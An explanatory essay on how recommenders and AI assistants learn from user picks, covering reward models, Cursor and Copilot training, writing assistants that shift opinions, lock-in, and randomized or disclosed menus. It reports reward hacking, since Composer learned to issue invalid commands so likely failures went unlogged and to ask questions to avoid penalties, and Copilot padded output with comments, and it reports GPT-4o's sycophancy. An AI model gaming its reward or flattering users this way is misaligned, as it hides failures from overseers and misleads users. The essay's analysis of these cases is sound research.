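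A draft can also contain reasons. A film's title is the same whoever recommends it, but a paragraph about the death penalty may change the opinion the user relies on to decide whether to keep it. This pull adds to the endorsement effect.

Being able to type something else is an advantage over a film menu, because it adds options to the log that the model didn't write. But typing takes effort. Suppose the user values her own blunt version 0.5 more than the formal draft, but the effort of typing it subtracts 1 from that value. By the logit formula, she keeps the draft 62% of the time, and a program that ignores the effort concludes that she prefers the draft by 0.5. Convenience has the same effect here as the badge in the film example.

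### How picks become a reward model

A film service can estimate one utility per film, but an assistant rarely writes the same draft twice, so its developer needs a model that can score new text. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) use a standard approach. They describe each option by a list of features, make its reward a weighted sum of those features, and assume that people pick according to the logit model, also called the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options. The program adjusts the weights to make the logged picks as probable as possible. The resulting reward model can score any new draft.

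For example, if users pick a draft 62% of the time when it is 100 words longer than an otherwise similar one, the program learns a weight of 0.5 per 100 words. It then predicts a 92% chance that users would pick a draft with 500 extra words, although its training data may contain no such comparison.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the next step, in which the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This repeats many times, with new replies each time. In the example, the drafts would get longer, and the reward model would increasingly score drafts of lengths that no user had judged. The feedback loop is complete when the company shows the new drafts to users and trains on their reactions.

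Schacht and colleagues generate options meant to reveal as much as possible about the user's weights with each pick. In their tests on a text-to-image model, this method needed fewer comparisons than random options did. The test preferences came from formulas or from another language model. The choice model has no term for an endorsement effect.

### Code completion trained on acceptance

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the feature on these responses, using more than 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion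 is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The training method needs reactions to the current version's own suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version and collects responses to it every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of opportunities. The improvement was mainly a drop in unwanted suggestions.

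When the assistant makes no suggestion, it also gets no data on whether the user would have accepted one. If the model wrongly estimates a 20% chance of acceptance in some situation, it will stop making suggestions there, and only those it still makes at random can reveal the mistake.

Rejections are hard to interpret too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system built on an open coding assistant. The system logs a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or edits something else. The record is the same whether the programmer disliked the suggestion, didn't notice it or paused to think.

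GitHub originally optimized its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, but its *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep, which excludes code they accept and then replace. An early version trained with rewards made its completions too long by padding them with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for those comments.

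Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

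They also describe two faults that the training introduced. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply if the company hadn't noticed and changed the reward. In both cases the model affected which of its failures were logged. A film recommender can do this only by choosing which films to show.

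### Learning from edits, repeated requests and thanks

An edit gives the system more information than a rejection, because it shows what the user wanted instead. *Designing with Cinematic Language* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes CineAssist, a video tool that learns from the camera settings people choose and the changes they make. The tool looks for preferences that recur across similar tasks and asks the user to confirm them before applying them again. Without that confirmation, a setting the user accepted once could become the default, and the user could then keep accepting it because it is the default.

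In *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for preferences in the instructions that people repeatedly give a chatbot. They studied 1,445 prompts from nine experienced users and found that people kept instructions that worked and dropped those that didn't. One participant would reword a prompt that performed badly, even if it accurately described what they wanted. A history of successful prompts is therefore partly a record of what the model does well. If people stop asking for something because the model is bad at it, it will look from the log as if nobody wants it.

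Users' reactions are even less reliable when users can't check the assistant's work. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models perform 30 simulated tasks a day and retrained them every night on the attempts a judge accepted. The experiment included 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. In one set of tasks, customers could see the conversation but not whether the assistant had done what they asked. The judge, a program that read the customers' reactions, interpreted them correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

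In a shopping task where users knew the outcome, an early version of this program mistook users politely giving up for approval, and performance collapsed in three of its five runs. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and it stayed close to ideal performance for two weeks in four of five runs. It then declined as usable lessons became scarce. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to end with worse results (a rank correlation of −0.81). The users were simulated, but real people also commonly thank someone for an effort that didn't help.

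### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it was sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Neither account reports a version trained without the ratings, so how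 much they contributed is unknown.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the automated evaluations looked good and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, patterns of use, and which of two replies people prefer side by side. OpenAI was therefore testing the model partly on the same kind of approval it had used for training. If users reward flattery, training will produce more of it, and the increase will look like progress in the test.

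People may really have enjoyed the flattering answers, so this isn't quite the endorsement effect. Unlike a film, a reply can praise the person choosing it, and the pleasure of reading it may be a poor guide to whether the advice was good. A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't separate that pleasure from the quality of the advice. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviews the feedback tools of 32 products and makes the related point that yes-or-no votes reveal little about which aspect of an answer people liked.

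### Suggestions that change what people write

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested ways to continue the text, and the researchers had secretly set it to argue either for or against social media.

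Whether the assistant favoured or opposed social media, people who used it were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue the assistant's side. Laziness explains some of this shift, but posts by people who took four to six minutes still moved 0.20 towards the assistant's side on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.38 for people who finished in under 160 seconds. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and accepted only 11.5% whole.

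In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, much smaller than the change in the posts. Few people noticed the slant. 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed.

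*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) extended this to 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments, with topics such as standardized testing and voting rights for felons. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, they moved further than when people read prepared arguments. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale and adds that it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. If that is right, deleting accepted suggestions from the training data wouldn't remove all the influence, because some of it would remain in the sentences people typed themselves.

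One reason may be that the assistant affects which ideas people consider. *Reactive Writers* (2026) finds that people writing with an opinionated assistant spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on judging and developing the ideas it presents.

The assistants in these experiments were deliberately one-sided, so the results don't show how much an ordinary assistant shifts opinions. Ordinary assistants are not neutral either. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes that AI-assisted text leans towards particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns, and that hundreds of millions of people now write with AI help.

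### The lock-in hypothesis

If models learn from people whom earlier models have influenced, beliefs might pass back and forth between them and become harder to change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with one assistant and *N* − 1 users, who all estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps taking her own noisy measurements. In every round, the assistant combines the users' beliefs, and each user combines the assistant's belief with her own evidence. The users mistakenly treat the assistant as an independent source, so they count their own evidence again each time it comes back to them through the assistant.

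Let λ₁ be the weight that the assistant gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the assistant's. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

and fail to do so if the product is larger. The product works much like *k* in the example of the displayed score. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, it is 1.21. Every trip to the assistant and back then multiplies the total weight of an old belief by 1.21, or by 6.7 after ten trips. New measurements arrive too slowly to compete, so chance errors in the earliest ones determine what everybody ends up believing. With both weights at 0.09, ten trips shrink the old belief's weight to 0.12, and new evidence wins.

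The threshold seems easy to cross because the assistant adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their beliefs instead, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the assistant more than they trust themselves.

The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a language model played people with opinions on four contested topics. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized the group's views, and opinions on all four topics converged near one extreme. The simulated people received no new evidence from outside, and in the mathematical model such evidence is what opposes lock-in.

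To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues used a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a public site. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The clearer result is that the trend bent downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed effects in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant.

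The researchers call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, any of which could change what people type. The researchers also don't trace influenced messages into the new version's training data.

Each half of the loop therefore has direct evidence. Cursor has measured how users' reactions change a deployed model, and the writing experiments have measured how a model's suggestions change people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a laboratory study that combined the two halves for a simple judgement. People decided whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and could then revise their answer after seeing that of an AI trained on slightly biased human judgements. They changed their answer on about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed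 and 0.3% when it agreed, and their own judgements became more biased. It is still an inference that the same thing happens to opinions through a widely used assistant over successive versions.

### Stated preferences or observed use

A system could avoid learning from influenced behaviour by asking people what they want, but Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. They showed 50 people pairs of email descriptions and asked which email they would rather have AI help with, collecting 750 choices in total. Participants afterwards ranked urgency as the most important factor, narrowly ahead of writing effort, but effort had the largest effect on their choices and urgency had no detectable effect on its own.

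A rule that weighted the factors by participants' rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on the choices themselves. Lai and colleagues conclude that assistants should learn from what users do rather than from surveys.

The experiment is good evidence that choices between neutral descriptions are more informative than rankings of abstract factors, but it doesn't show that a log of accepted drafts would be too. Participants chose before any assistant had written anything, so no draft could persuade them or save them typing. People would accept more of an assistant's drafts for difficult emails partly because writing those emails themselves would be more work, and a program learning from the log could wrongly count this as approval of what the drafts said.

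The form of the question also matters. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 replies from 21 language models. The participants had first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. These priorities partly matched their ratings of the replies when other participants' impressions determined which models had a quality, but not when the researchers measured the quality from the text. The priorities also didn't predict how much weight a person gave to length, which was among the features most closely associated with ratings.

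Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Still, using information about the individual improved predictions of unseen choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's combined preferences improved them by 1.11 points. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate personal weights well.

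One advantage of a request for shorter answers over an accepted draft is that the user wrote it. But the request still depends on the assistant. People ask for shorter answers because the ones they got were too long, and the *Promptile* interviews suggest they may stop asking if asking doesn't work.

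## Randomized menus: what they identify and what they cost

Accepted drafts, edits and even explicit requests all depend partly on what the system offered beforehand. A service can weaken that dependence by leaving part of the menu to chance. In a randomized menu, chance partly determines the options, their order or their labels, and the service knows the probabilities. What it can learn depends on which of these it randomizes:

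| What varies by chance | What the service can estimate | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Which options appear | How people compare the options, without choice set confounding | Liking an option and trusting the service that offered it |
| The order | The total effect of rank on picks | Noticing a high-ranked option and trusting its rank |
| The label or badge | The total pull of the label | Reading the label as advice and having one's eye caught by it |

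### Random options

According to *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026), the Japanese fashion shop ZOZOTOWN showed each visitor three items picked at random from 80, with equal chances, and recorded the clicks for seven days. The menus therefore didn't depend on the chooser, which is one of the conditions under which Tomlinson and colleagues showed that pooled picks match average preferences. The shop's earlier estimates also didn't affect which items each visitor saw.

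People who don't know that a menu is random will still read it as advice. In the earlier film example, a typical menu of ten contained six films that suited the subscriber, and a random one contained two. If one menu in twenty is random, the average menu contains 5.8 suitable films, so the subscriber has almost no reason to trust the service less.

Whether her trust distorts the estimates depends on what the service compares. Let being offered add the same amount *c* to the utility of every option on the menu. In the logit model, the chance that she picks option *i* is

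P(i) = exp(u_i + c) / Σ exp(u_j + c) = exp(c) exp(u_i) / [exp(c) Σ exp(u_j)] = exp(u_i) / Σ exp(u_j)

where the sums run over the menu. The factor exp(*c*) cancels, so her picks show the differences between options as if she had no trust in the service at all.

Usually she can also choose nothing. The service didn't recommend that, so *c* doesn't apply to it. If choosing nothing has a utility of 0, the formula becomes

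P(i) = exp(u_i + c) / [1 + Σ exp(u_j + c)]

and the log-odds of picking *i* rather than nothing are u_i + c. The pull is still there in full. With film A at a utility of 0 and film B at 0.5, the picks look like this:

| Pull of being offered | Picks A | Picks B | Picks nothing | B's estimated lead over A | B's estimated lead over nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 45% | 27% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
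| 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Random options can therefore show which film people prefer while exaggerating how much they want either. This is a particular problem for an assistant that offers a single draft, because the draft can only be compared with ignoring it, so the pull toward whatever is offered never cancels out.

Being offered an option can make it more appealing, and this effect cancels out of a comparison between two options only if it is equal for both. Someone who already knows film A learns little from seeing it on a menu, but might learn something from being offered an unfamiliar film B. If being offered adds 0.2 to A's appeal and 0.8 to B's, the service will overestimate B's lead over A by 0.6, even if its menus are random.

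Random menus don't remove the bias from ratings either, because people still choose an item from the menu and rate only what they chose. Schmit and Riquelme point out that randomization would give unbiased ratings only if the platform assigned the items itself, and it can't make a traveller stay at a particular hotel. They suggest small experiments to measure the bias.

### Random order

*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) analyses 166,039 hotel searches on Expedia from November 2012 to June 2013. In about 30% of them, Expedia listed the matching hotels in random order. In the other searches, better hotels tended to be higher up, so a hotel near the top could get more clicks because of its rank or its quality. In the shuffled searches, the hotels at each rank are equally good on average, so any difference in clicks between ranks comes from rank alone. *Learning in Position-Aware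 Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026) therefore uses only the shuffled searches to estimate the effect of each rank and the appeal of each hotel.

Menus still depend on the chooser after shuffling, since someone looking for a beach resort gets different hotels from someone looking for a weekend in Paris. Exposure and trust bias both favour the top hotel, and over many shuffles every hotel on the list gets an equal share of both advantages. This is enough to rank the hotels by appeal, but it doesn't show how much of the top position's advantage comes from each.

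Hager and colleagues showed that a service can swap a few results instead of shuffling whole lists, provided the swaps link all the ranks.

### Random labels

In the badge example, a user prefers B by 0.5 and the badge is worth 1, so a badge that always stays on A makes the wrong ranking confirm itself. If the service tosses a coin to place the badge on each occasion, it gets these results:

| Film with the badge | B's share of picks | Log-odds for B |
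|---|---|---|
| A | 37.8% | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| B | 81.8% | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Average | 59.8% | 0.5 |

As before, the average of the two log-odds is the true gap, and half their difference, (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1, is the badge's pull.

A program that ignores the badge and pools the picks uses only B's overall share, which is 59.8%. The log-odds of that share are ln(0.598 / 0.402), or about 0.40, which puts the right film ahead but understates its lead. Without any badge, B would get 62%. A badge on A lowers B's share by 24 percentage points, while a badge on B raises it by only 20, because shares change less as they approach 100%. A stronger badge makes the error worse. If it were worth 3, the pooled estimate of B's lead would be only 0.09.

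The coin that decides where the badge goes doesn't have to be fair. When the service put the badge on A 90% of the time, the pooled picks favoured A. Propensity weighting would count each pick from the rarer placement nine times as heavily, which brings the pooled estimate back to 0.40. Weighting can therefore restore the right order when the badge is placed by chance, but not when it always stays on the same option. A program with a term for the badge recovers the full 0.5 without weights.

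This assumes that the badge helps both films equally. If it adds 1 to A but 2 to B, the log-odds are −0.5 and 2.5, and their average is 1, twice the true gap of 0.5. The service can avoid this error by sometimes showing the two films with no badge. Those picks reveal the true gap, and comparing them with the badged picks gives the badge's effect on each film.

Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht (2024), in *The Value of Platform Endorsement*, analysed a 27-day experiment that a large freelance marketplace ran on 598,772 users in 2019. The platform's algorithm selected some services for their quality. About half the users saw a badge on these services, and the others saw search results ranked by the same algorithm but without the badge. Among users who came across an eligible service, the badge raised clicks on the selected services by 25.0% and sales by 40.6%.

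Orders per user rose by 3.1%, and two-thirds of the extra orders went to services without a badge. A logit model in which the badge makes only one option more appealing predicts that all the others will lose orders. Bairathi and colleagues tested several explanations and favour the idea that the badge made users think better of the whole platform. That would make every option more appealing, and the effect could show up only because users were also free to buy nothing. But unbadged services close to a badged one lost orders, so a single badge term wouldn't describe these buyers well.

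Comparing the growth in badged and unbadged sales gives a pull of roughly 0.3 on the logit scale. This is much less than the 1 in the film example, and it may include extra attention the badge attracted.

A service can also randomize two things at once. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) did this in a mock shop where the customers were AI shopping agents. It varied position and badges independently, so the same choices could be used to estimate the effect of each. Depending on the model, the estimated effect of being in the top row was between 0.34 and 1.22, and that of an "Overall Pick" badge was between 0.80 and 1.90. These estimates are for three models from 2025, not for people. An update to one model switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so an effect measured once may not stay accurate. A service that relies on such estimates needs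 to keep some randomization running.

### Randomizing a small part of the menu

Few services would randomize everything. The Chinese video app Kuaishou replaced individual recommended videos with random ones at a fixed probability, without telling users. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) released the resulting data in *KuaiRand*, which records 1,186,059 showings of random videos to 27,285 people over about two weeks.

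Some earlier public datasets with random items are larger but don't identify the users. Yahoo! R6A, for example, records nearly 46 million interactions with 271 randomly shown news items. Others are much smaller. For Yahoo! R3, 5,400 people rated ten random items each, and for Coat, 290 people rated 16 each. These people hadn't chosen the items, so their ratings avoid the bias that Schmit and Riquelme describe. They knew they were answering questions, whereas Kuaishou's users were just watching videos.

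KuaiRand also has gaps in the videos and users it covers. The random videos came from a pool of 7,583, while ordinary recommendations included 32 million. Videos outside the pool were never shown at random, so the random data is informative about them only if they resemble videos in the pool. Gao and colleagues started with more than 200,000 users and kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos, which probably favours heavy users.

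They withheld the probability of a random replacement for commercial reasons. This doesn't matter to someone studying only the random videos, which all had the same chance of appearing. But anyone who wants to combine them with the ordinary recommendations needs to know how likely each video was to appear by either route. A service running its own experiment can avoid this problem by logging the probability with every menu.

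A small probability of showing an option makes estimates less precise. *The (Marginal) Value of a Search Ad* (2026) compares what happens with and without an advertisement. With propensity weighting, it gives the variance as 1 / [*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the chance of showing the advertisement. The variance is 4 when *p* is one half and 101 when *p* is 1 in 100, so the rarer display requires about 25 times as many occasions for the same precision. The paper's bidding program therefore chooses between the highest and lowest bids with equal probability when its estimates are too uncertain.

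In the badge example, if a fair coin decides which film gets the badge, the 95% margin of error on B's lead after 1,000 picks is about 0.15. The margin rises to 0.26 if B gets the badge only 10% of the time, and to roughly 0.8 at 1%, which is too wide to establish which film people prefer.

Rare clicks add to the problem. Click rates in the ZOZOTOWN experiment ranged from 0.12% to 0.78%, and estimating a rate of 0.12% to within a fifth of its value takes about 80,000 showings.

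### What exploration costs

Engineers use the word exploration for showing people items that the system is unsure about, in order to learn more. The usual objection is that it gives some users worse menus. On Facebook Watch, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, measured this cost separately from the benefit. They divided users into four groups for four weeks, depending on whether users saw exploratory videos and whether the recommender had trained on data from such videos. Both versions of the recommender had the same amount of training data. The table shows the change in engagement:

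| | Trained without exploration data | Trained with exploration data |
|---|---|---|
| No exploratory videos | Baseline | +0.28% |
| Exploratory videos in about 6% of places | −0.53% | No significant change |

The people who did best got the improved recommender without having to explore. A service could therefore explore with a small share of its users and give everyone the improved recommender, although less data would presumably bring a smaller improvement. Fewer people would get worse menus, but the objection would be stronger because those people would get them for the sake of others. Rotating the users who explore would at least share the burden.

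Facebook also limited its exploration, using Thompson sampling to choose among video creators similar to those the user already liked. Uniformly random videos would probably have performed worse.

Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, tried something closer to random selection in the video feed of the shopping platform Taobao by inserting random videos from categories that the user hadn't seen recently. The number of categories users discovered rose by 0.12% and total views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant. When they instead recycled videos that the ranking program had scored highly in the previous 30 days but never shown, discovered categories rose by 3.47% and completed views by 2.62%.

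They conclude that random insertion isn't worth the risk, which is reasonable if the aim is to help users discover new things. But the experiment measured what users did, not what the ranking program learned. Recycling the program's highest-scored videos still ties the menu to its estimates, so a video it wrongly scores low is never shown. Their data suggest that there are errors to correct. The program overpredicted clicks by about 15% on videos from unfamiliar categories and by 4% on the rest.

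*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter, tested at Google, that involves a similar compromise. The filter stops a new video from reaching a user if the program predicts that she will like it much less than viewers do on average. Exploratory showings fell by 20%, but the number of videos available to recommend still grew by 10%. However, if the prediction is wrong, the filter removes the showing that could have revealed the error. Wang and colleagues found some inaccuracy in the lowest predictions but report that it did not harm the filter's performance.

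### Measuring the long-term benefit

The benefits of exploration are harder to measure because an ordinary experiment divides the users but not the catalogue, so a good video found through exploration in one group soon reaches the other. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, therefore divided both on a large short-video platform, giving each group of users its own videos. One group's menus reserved places for new and little-watched videos. In that group, about 48% more videos went on to collect over 10,000 positive reactions in three months without further help.

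In a separate four-week experiment, Su and colleagues removed part of the catalogue at random. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. They infer from the two results that exploration has long-term benefits. This is plausible, but losing random videos isn't quite the same as never discovering new ones.

Dividing the catalogue can also distort the result. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a test that shrank the catalogue without changing the recommendation method. Completed views of new and under-explored posts fell by 19%, while those of established posts rose slightly.

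In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) rejected this design for Pinterest, partly because a smaller catalogue makes the service worse for users. They instead compared people who saw no new content with people who did, after removing an equal amount of content at random from the second group's catalogue. In the long run, better retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploration. This is good evidence that new content is worth exploring, but it doesn't measure the losses from random menus, because Pinterest mostly explored content that it expected people to like. Part of any long-term gain may also come from changes in users' tastes rather than from better estimates.

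### Too many possible menus

Even ZOZOTOWN's 80 items can form 82,160 menus of three. The shop had fewer than 20 visitors per menu, which produced too few clicks to estimate each menu's choice shares separately.

The logit model doesn't require this, because it assumes that the odds between two items are the same on every menu, so all the picks can be pooled. But random menus are also the best way to test that assumption, and the test needs many picks between the same two items on menus whose other items differ. A service could concentrate on menus where it expects the model to fail, such as those with two near-identical heist films, and repeat them often.

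A platform can also randomize categories instead of individual items. In the Netflix experiment, Zielnicki and colleagues assigned about a million users to each of eight groups for five weeks. In each group, titles from one category, such as scripted shows, replaced a random selection of other titles. The resulting changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests, so users probably noticed little. But such an experiment reveals more about substitution between categories than about the appeal of a particular title.

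### Options that don't exist yet

Drawing a reply uniformly from all possible texts would nearly always produce gibberish, so an assistant can instead raise the temperature, a setting that makes a language model's less likely words more probable. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a marketing system at Taobao that samples up to 32 candidates at a temperature of 1.5 and keeps the eight least similar. The system samples this way only in training, so users don't see those candidates.

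At a temperature of 1.5, the assistant that wrote 95% formal and 5% blunt emails would write about 88% formal and 12% blunt, if a single word determined the tone. Two drafts would then differ in tone 22% of the time instead of 9.5%. This is a useful gain, but an option that started at one in a billion would still have only about a one-in-a-million chance. Keeping the least similar drafts would help more, but a draft's chance of being kept would then depend on the other drafts, so the service could no longer read the draft's propensity from the model's word probabilities.

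A simpler method is to randomize the instructions. The service could ask the model for one formal draft and one blunt one and show them in random order, each with a one-half chance of coming first. Every choice would then give some evidence about tone, though the drafts would also differ in anything else the model changes when it writes bluntly, such as length. The method also covers only the qualities the developer thought to vary, so a user who wants something else will still have to type it herself.

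## Disclosed menus: telling users how the options were chosen

Users still read a random menu as advice if nobody tells them it is random. A disclosed menu comes with a statement of how the service composed it, so a subscriber can judge how much to infer from being offered an option. If she believes the statement and reasons correctly, the service also knows what she inferred and can account for that when learning from her choice.

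### Labelled and unlabelled random films

Suppose 80% of the films a service selects for a subscriber suit her, compared with 30% of films it draws at random, and one offered film in ten is random. If she knows these figures but not which films are random, an offered film suits her with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

If the service labels each film, the probability is 0.8 for a selected film and 0.3 for a random one.

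These policies produce very different logs. Say she sees a trailer before deciding. It appeals to her for three quarters of the films that would suit her and a quarter of those that wouldn't, and she watches a film if she thinks it has at least a 40% chance of suiting her. An unlabelled film starts at 75%. The trailer moves that to 90% or 50%, so she watches the film either way. A film labelled as random starts at 30%, and the trailer moves it to 56% or 12.5%, so she watches only if the trailer appeals. For 200 random films, the results are:

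| | Unlabelled | Labelled as random |
|---|---|---|
| Watched, and suits her | 60 | 45 |
| Watched, and doesn't suit her | 140 | 35 |
| Skipped, but would have suited her | 0 | 15 |
| Skipped, and wouldn't have suited her | 0 | 105 |

A service that learns from picks has reason to show the labels. Without them, the viewer watches everything, so her picks contain no information about her taste. With them, a pick raises the service's estimate for that film from 30% to 56%, and a skip lowers it to 12.5%.

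A service that learns from ratings has the opposite interest. It gets 200 ratings from an unbiased sample if it leaves the random films unlabelled, but only 80 if it labels them, all for films the user already expected to like. Without the labels, though, she sits through 140 films that don't suit her instead of 35.

When random films are unlabelled, the viewer can't tell them from the selected films, which she has learned to trust, so she trusts them too. But if more than about 27% of the films were random, she would start skipping any film with an unappealing trailer, including the selected ones.

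### Persuading people to try something untested

Economists have studied this conflict as a problem of incentives. Each user wants the best option now, but later users benefit if somebody tries the unknown one. Kremer, Mansour and Perry's *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (2014) shows that publishing everything leads to too little exploration.

Their example has two options, such as hotels. The first is worth between −1 and 5 and the second between −5 and 5, with all values equally likely, so they average 2 and 0. Guests arrive one at a time and know their place in the queue. Only the booking site sees how earlier stays turned out, but it can publish the results. If it does, the second guest tries the second hotel only if the first is worth less than 0, which has a 1 in 6 chance of being true. Otherwise, no guest ever tries the second hotel.

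The site can do better by publishing its rule and keeping the results to itself:

1. The first guest takes the first hotel, and the site learns its value.
2. The site sends the second guest to the second hotel if the first was worth 1 or less. Values from −1 to 1 average 0, the same as the second hotel, so she has no reason to refuse. The chance of a trial rises to 1 in 3.
3. The site sends the third guest to the second hotel in two cases. Either the second guest found it better, or nobody has tried it and the first hotel's value lies between 1 and a somewhat higher limit. She can't tell which case applies, and the good news in one makes up for the risk in the other.
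4. The site raises the limit for each later guest. Once it knows both values, it recommends the better hotel to everyone.

In the third step, the gain equals the loss when the limit is about 2.46. The paper gives 3.23, which doesn't match its formula. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of guests who take a risk stays below a fixed bound however many arrive later, so the average loss per guest shrinks towards zero.

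The guests know the rule but not the reason for any particular recommendation, like the subscriber who knows only that one film in ten is random. The paper mentions that Waze sometimes sends drivers down a road because it has no data on that road, and that it has to be careful about how often it does this.

Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, calculate how often a service can recommend untested items before people stop following its advice. Suppose 40 of 100 new films are good, and the service's own research has identified four of them. Subscribers watch a film only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being good. The service recommends the four films to everybody, and each of the other 96 to a randomly chosen sixth of subscribers. The average subscriber then gets four tested recommendations and 16 untested ones. Six of the untested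 films are good, so half of her 20 recommendations are good, which is just enough for her to follow them.

The general formula for the largest share of users who can get an untested recommendation is

(1 − *c*)ρ*p* / [*c*(1 − ρ*p*) − *p*(1 − ρ)]

where *p* is the share of films that are good, ρ is the chance that research identifies a good film, and *c* is the probability a user requires before watching. Here *p* is 0.4, ρ is 0.1 and *c* is 0.5, which gives one sixth. If the service went above this share, subscribers would ignore all its recommendations, including the tested ones. If it labelled the untested films, subscribers would give them a 37.5% chance and watch none of them.

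In the model, the chance of discovering that a good film is good equals the share of people who watch it. The service therefore expects to find six more good films and can recommend ten to the next group instead of four. But the first group is worse off. If a good film adds 1 to a subscriber's gain and watching any film subtracts 0.5, each subscriber in the first group would have gained 2 from the four tested films alone, but gains nothing when the untested films are included. Each subscriber in the next group gains 5 instead of 2, so the weighted total rises if the service gives the next group more than two thirds of the weight it gives the first.

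In the full model, which runs for longer, the service makes very few untested recommendations at first, because users know it can't have learned much about a new product. It makes more as its advice becomes more credible, and eventually stops if no good news arrives. Che and Hörner apply the same reasoning to search engines that shuffle results to give new pages a chance, and conclude that shuffling has to be infrequent.

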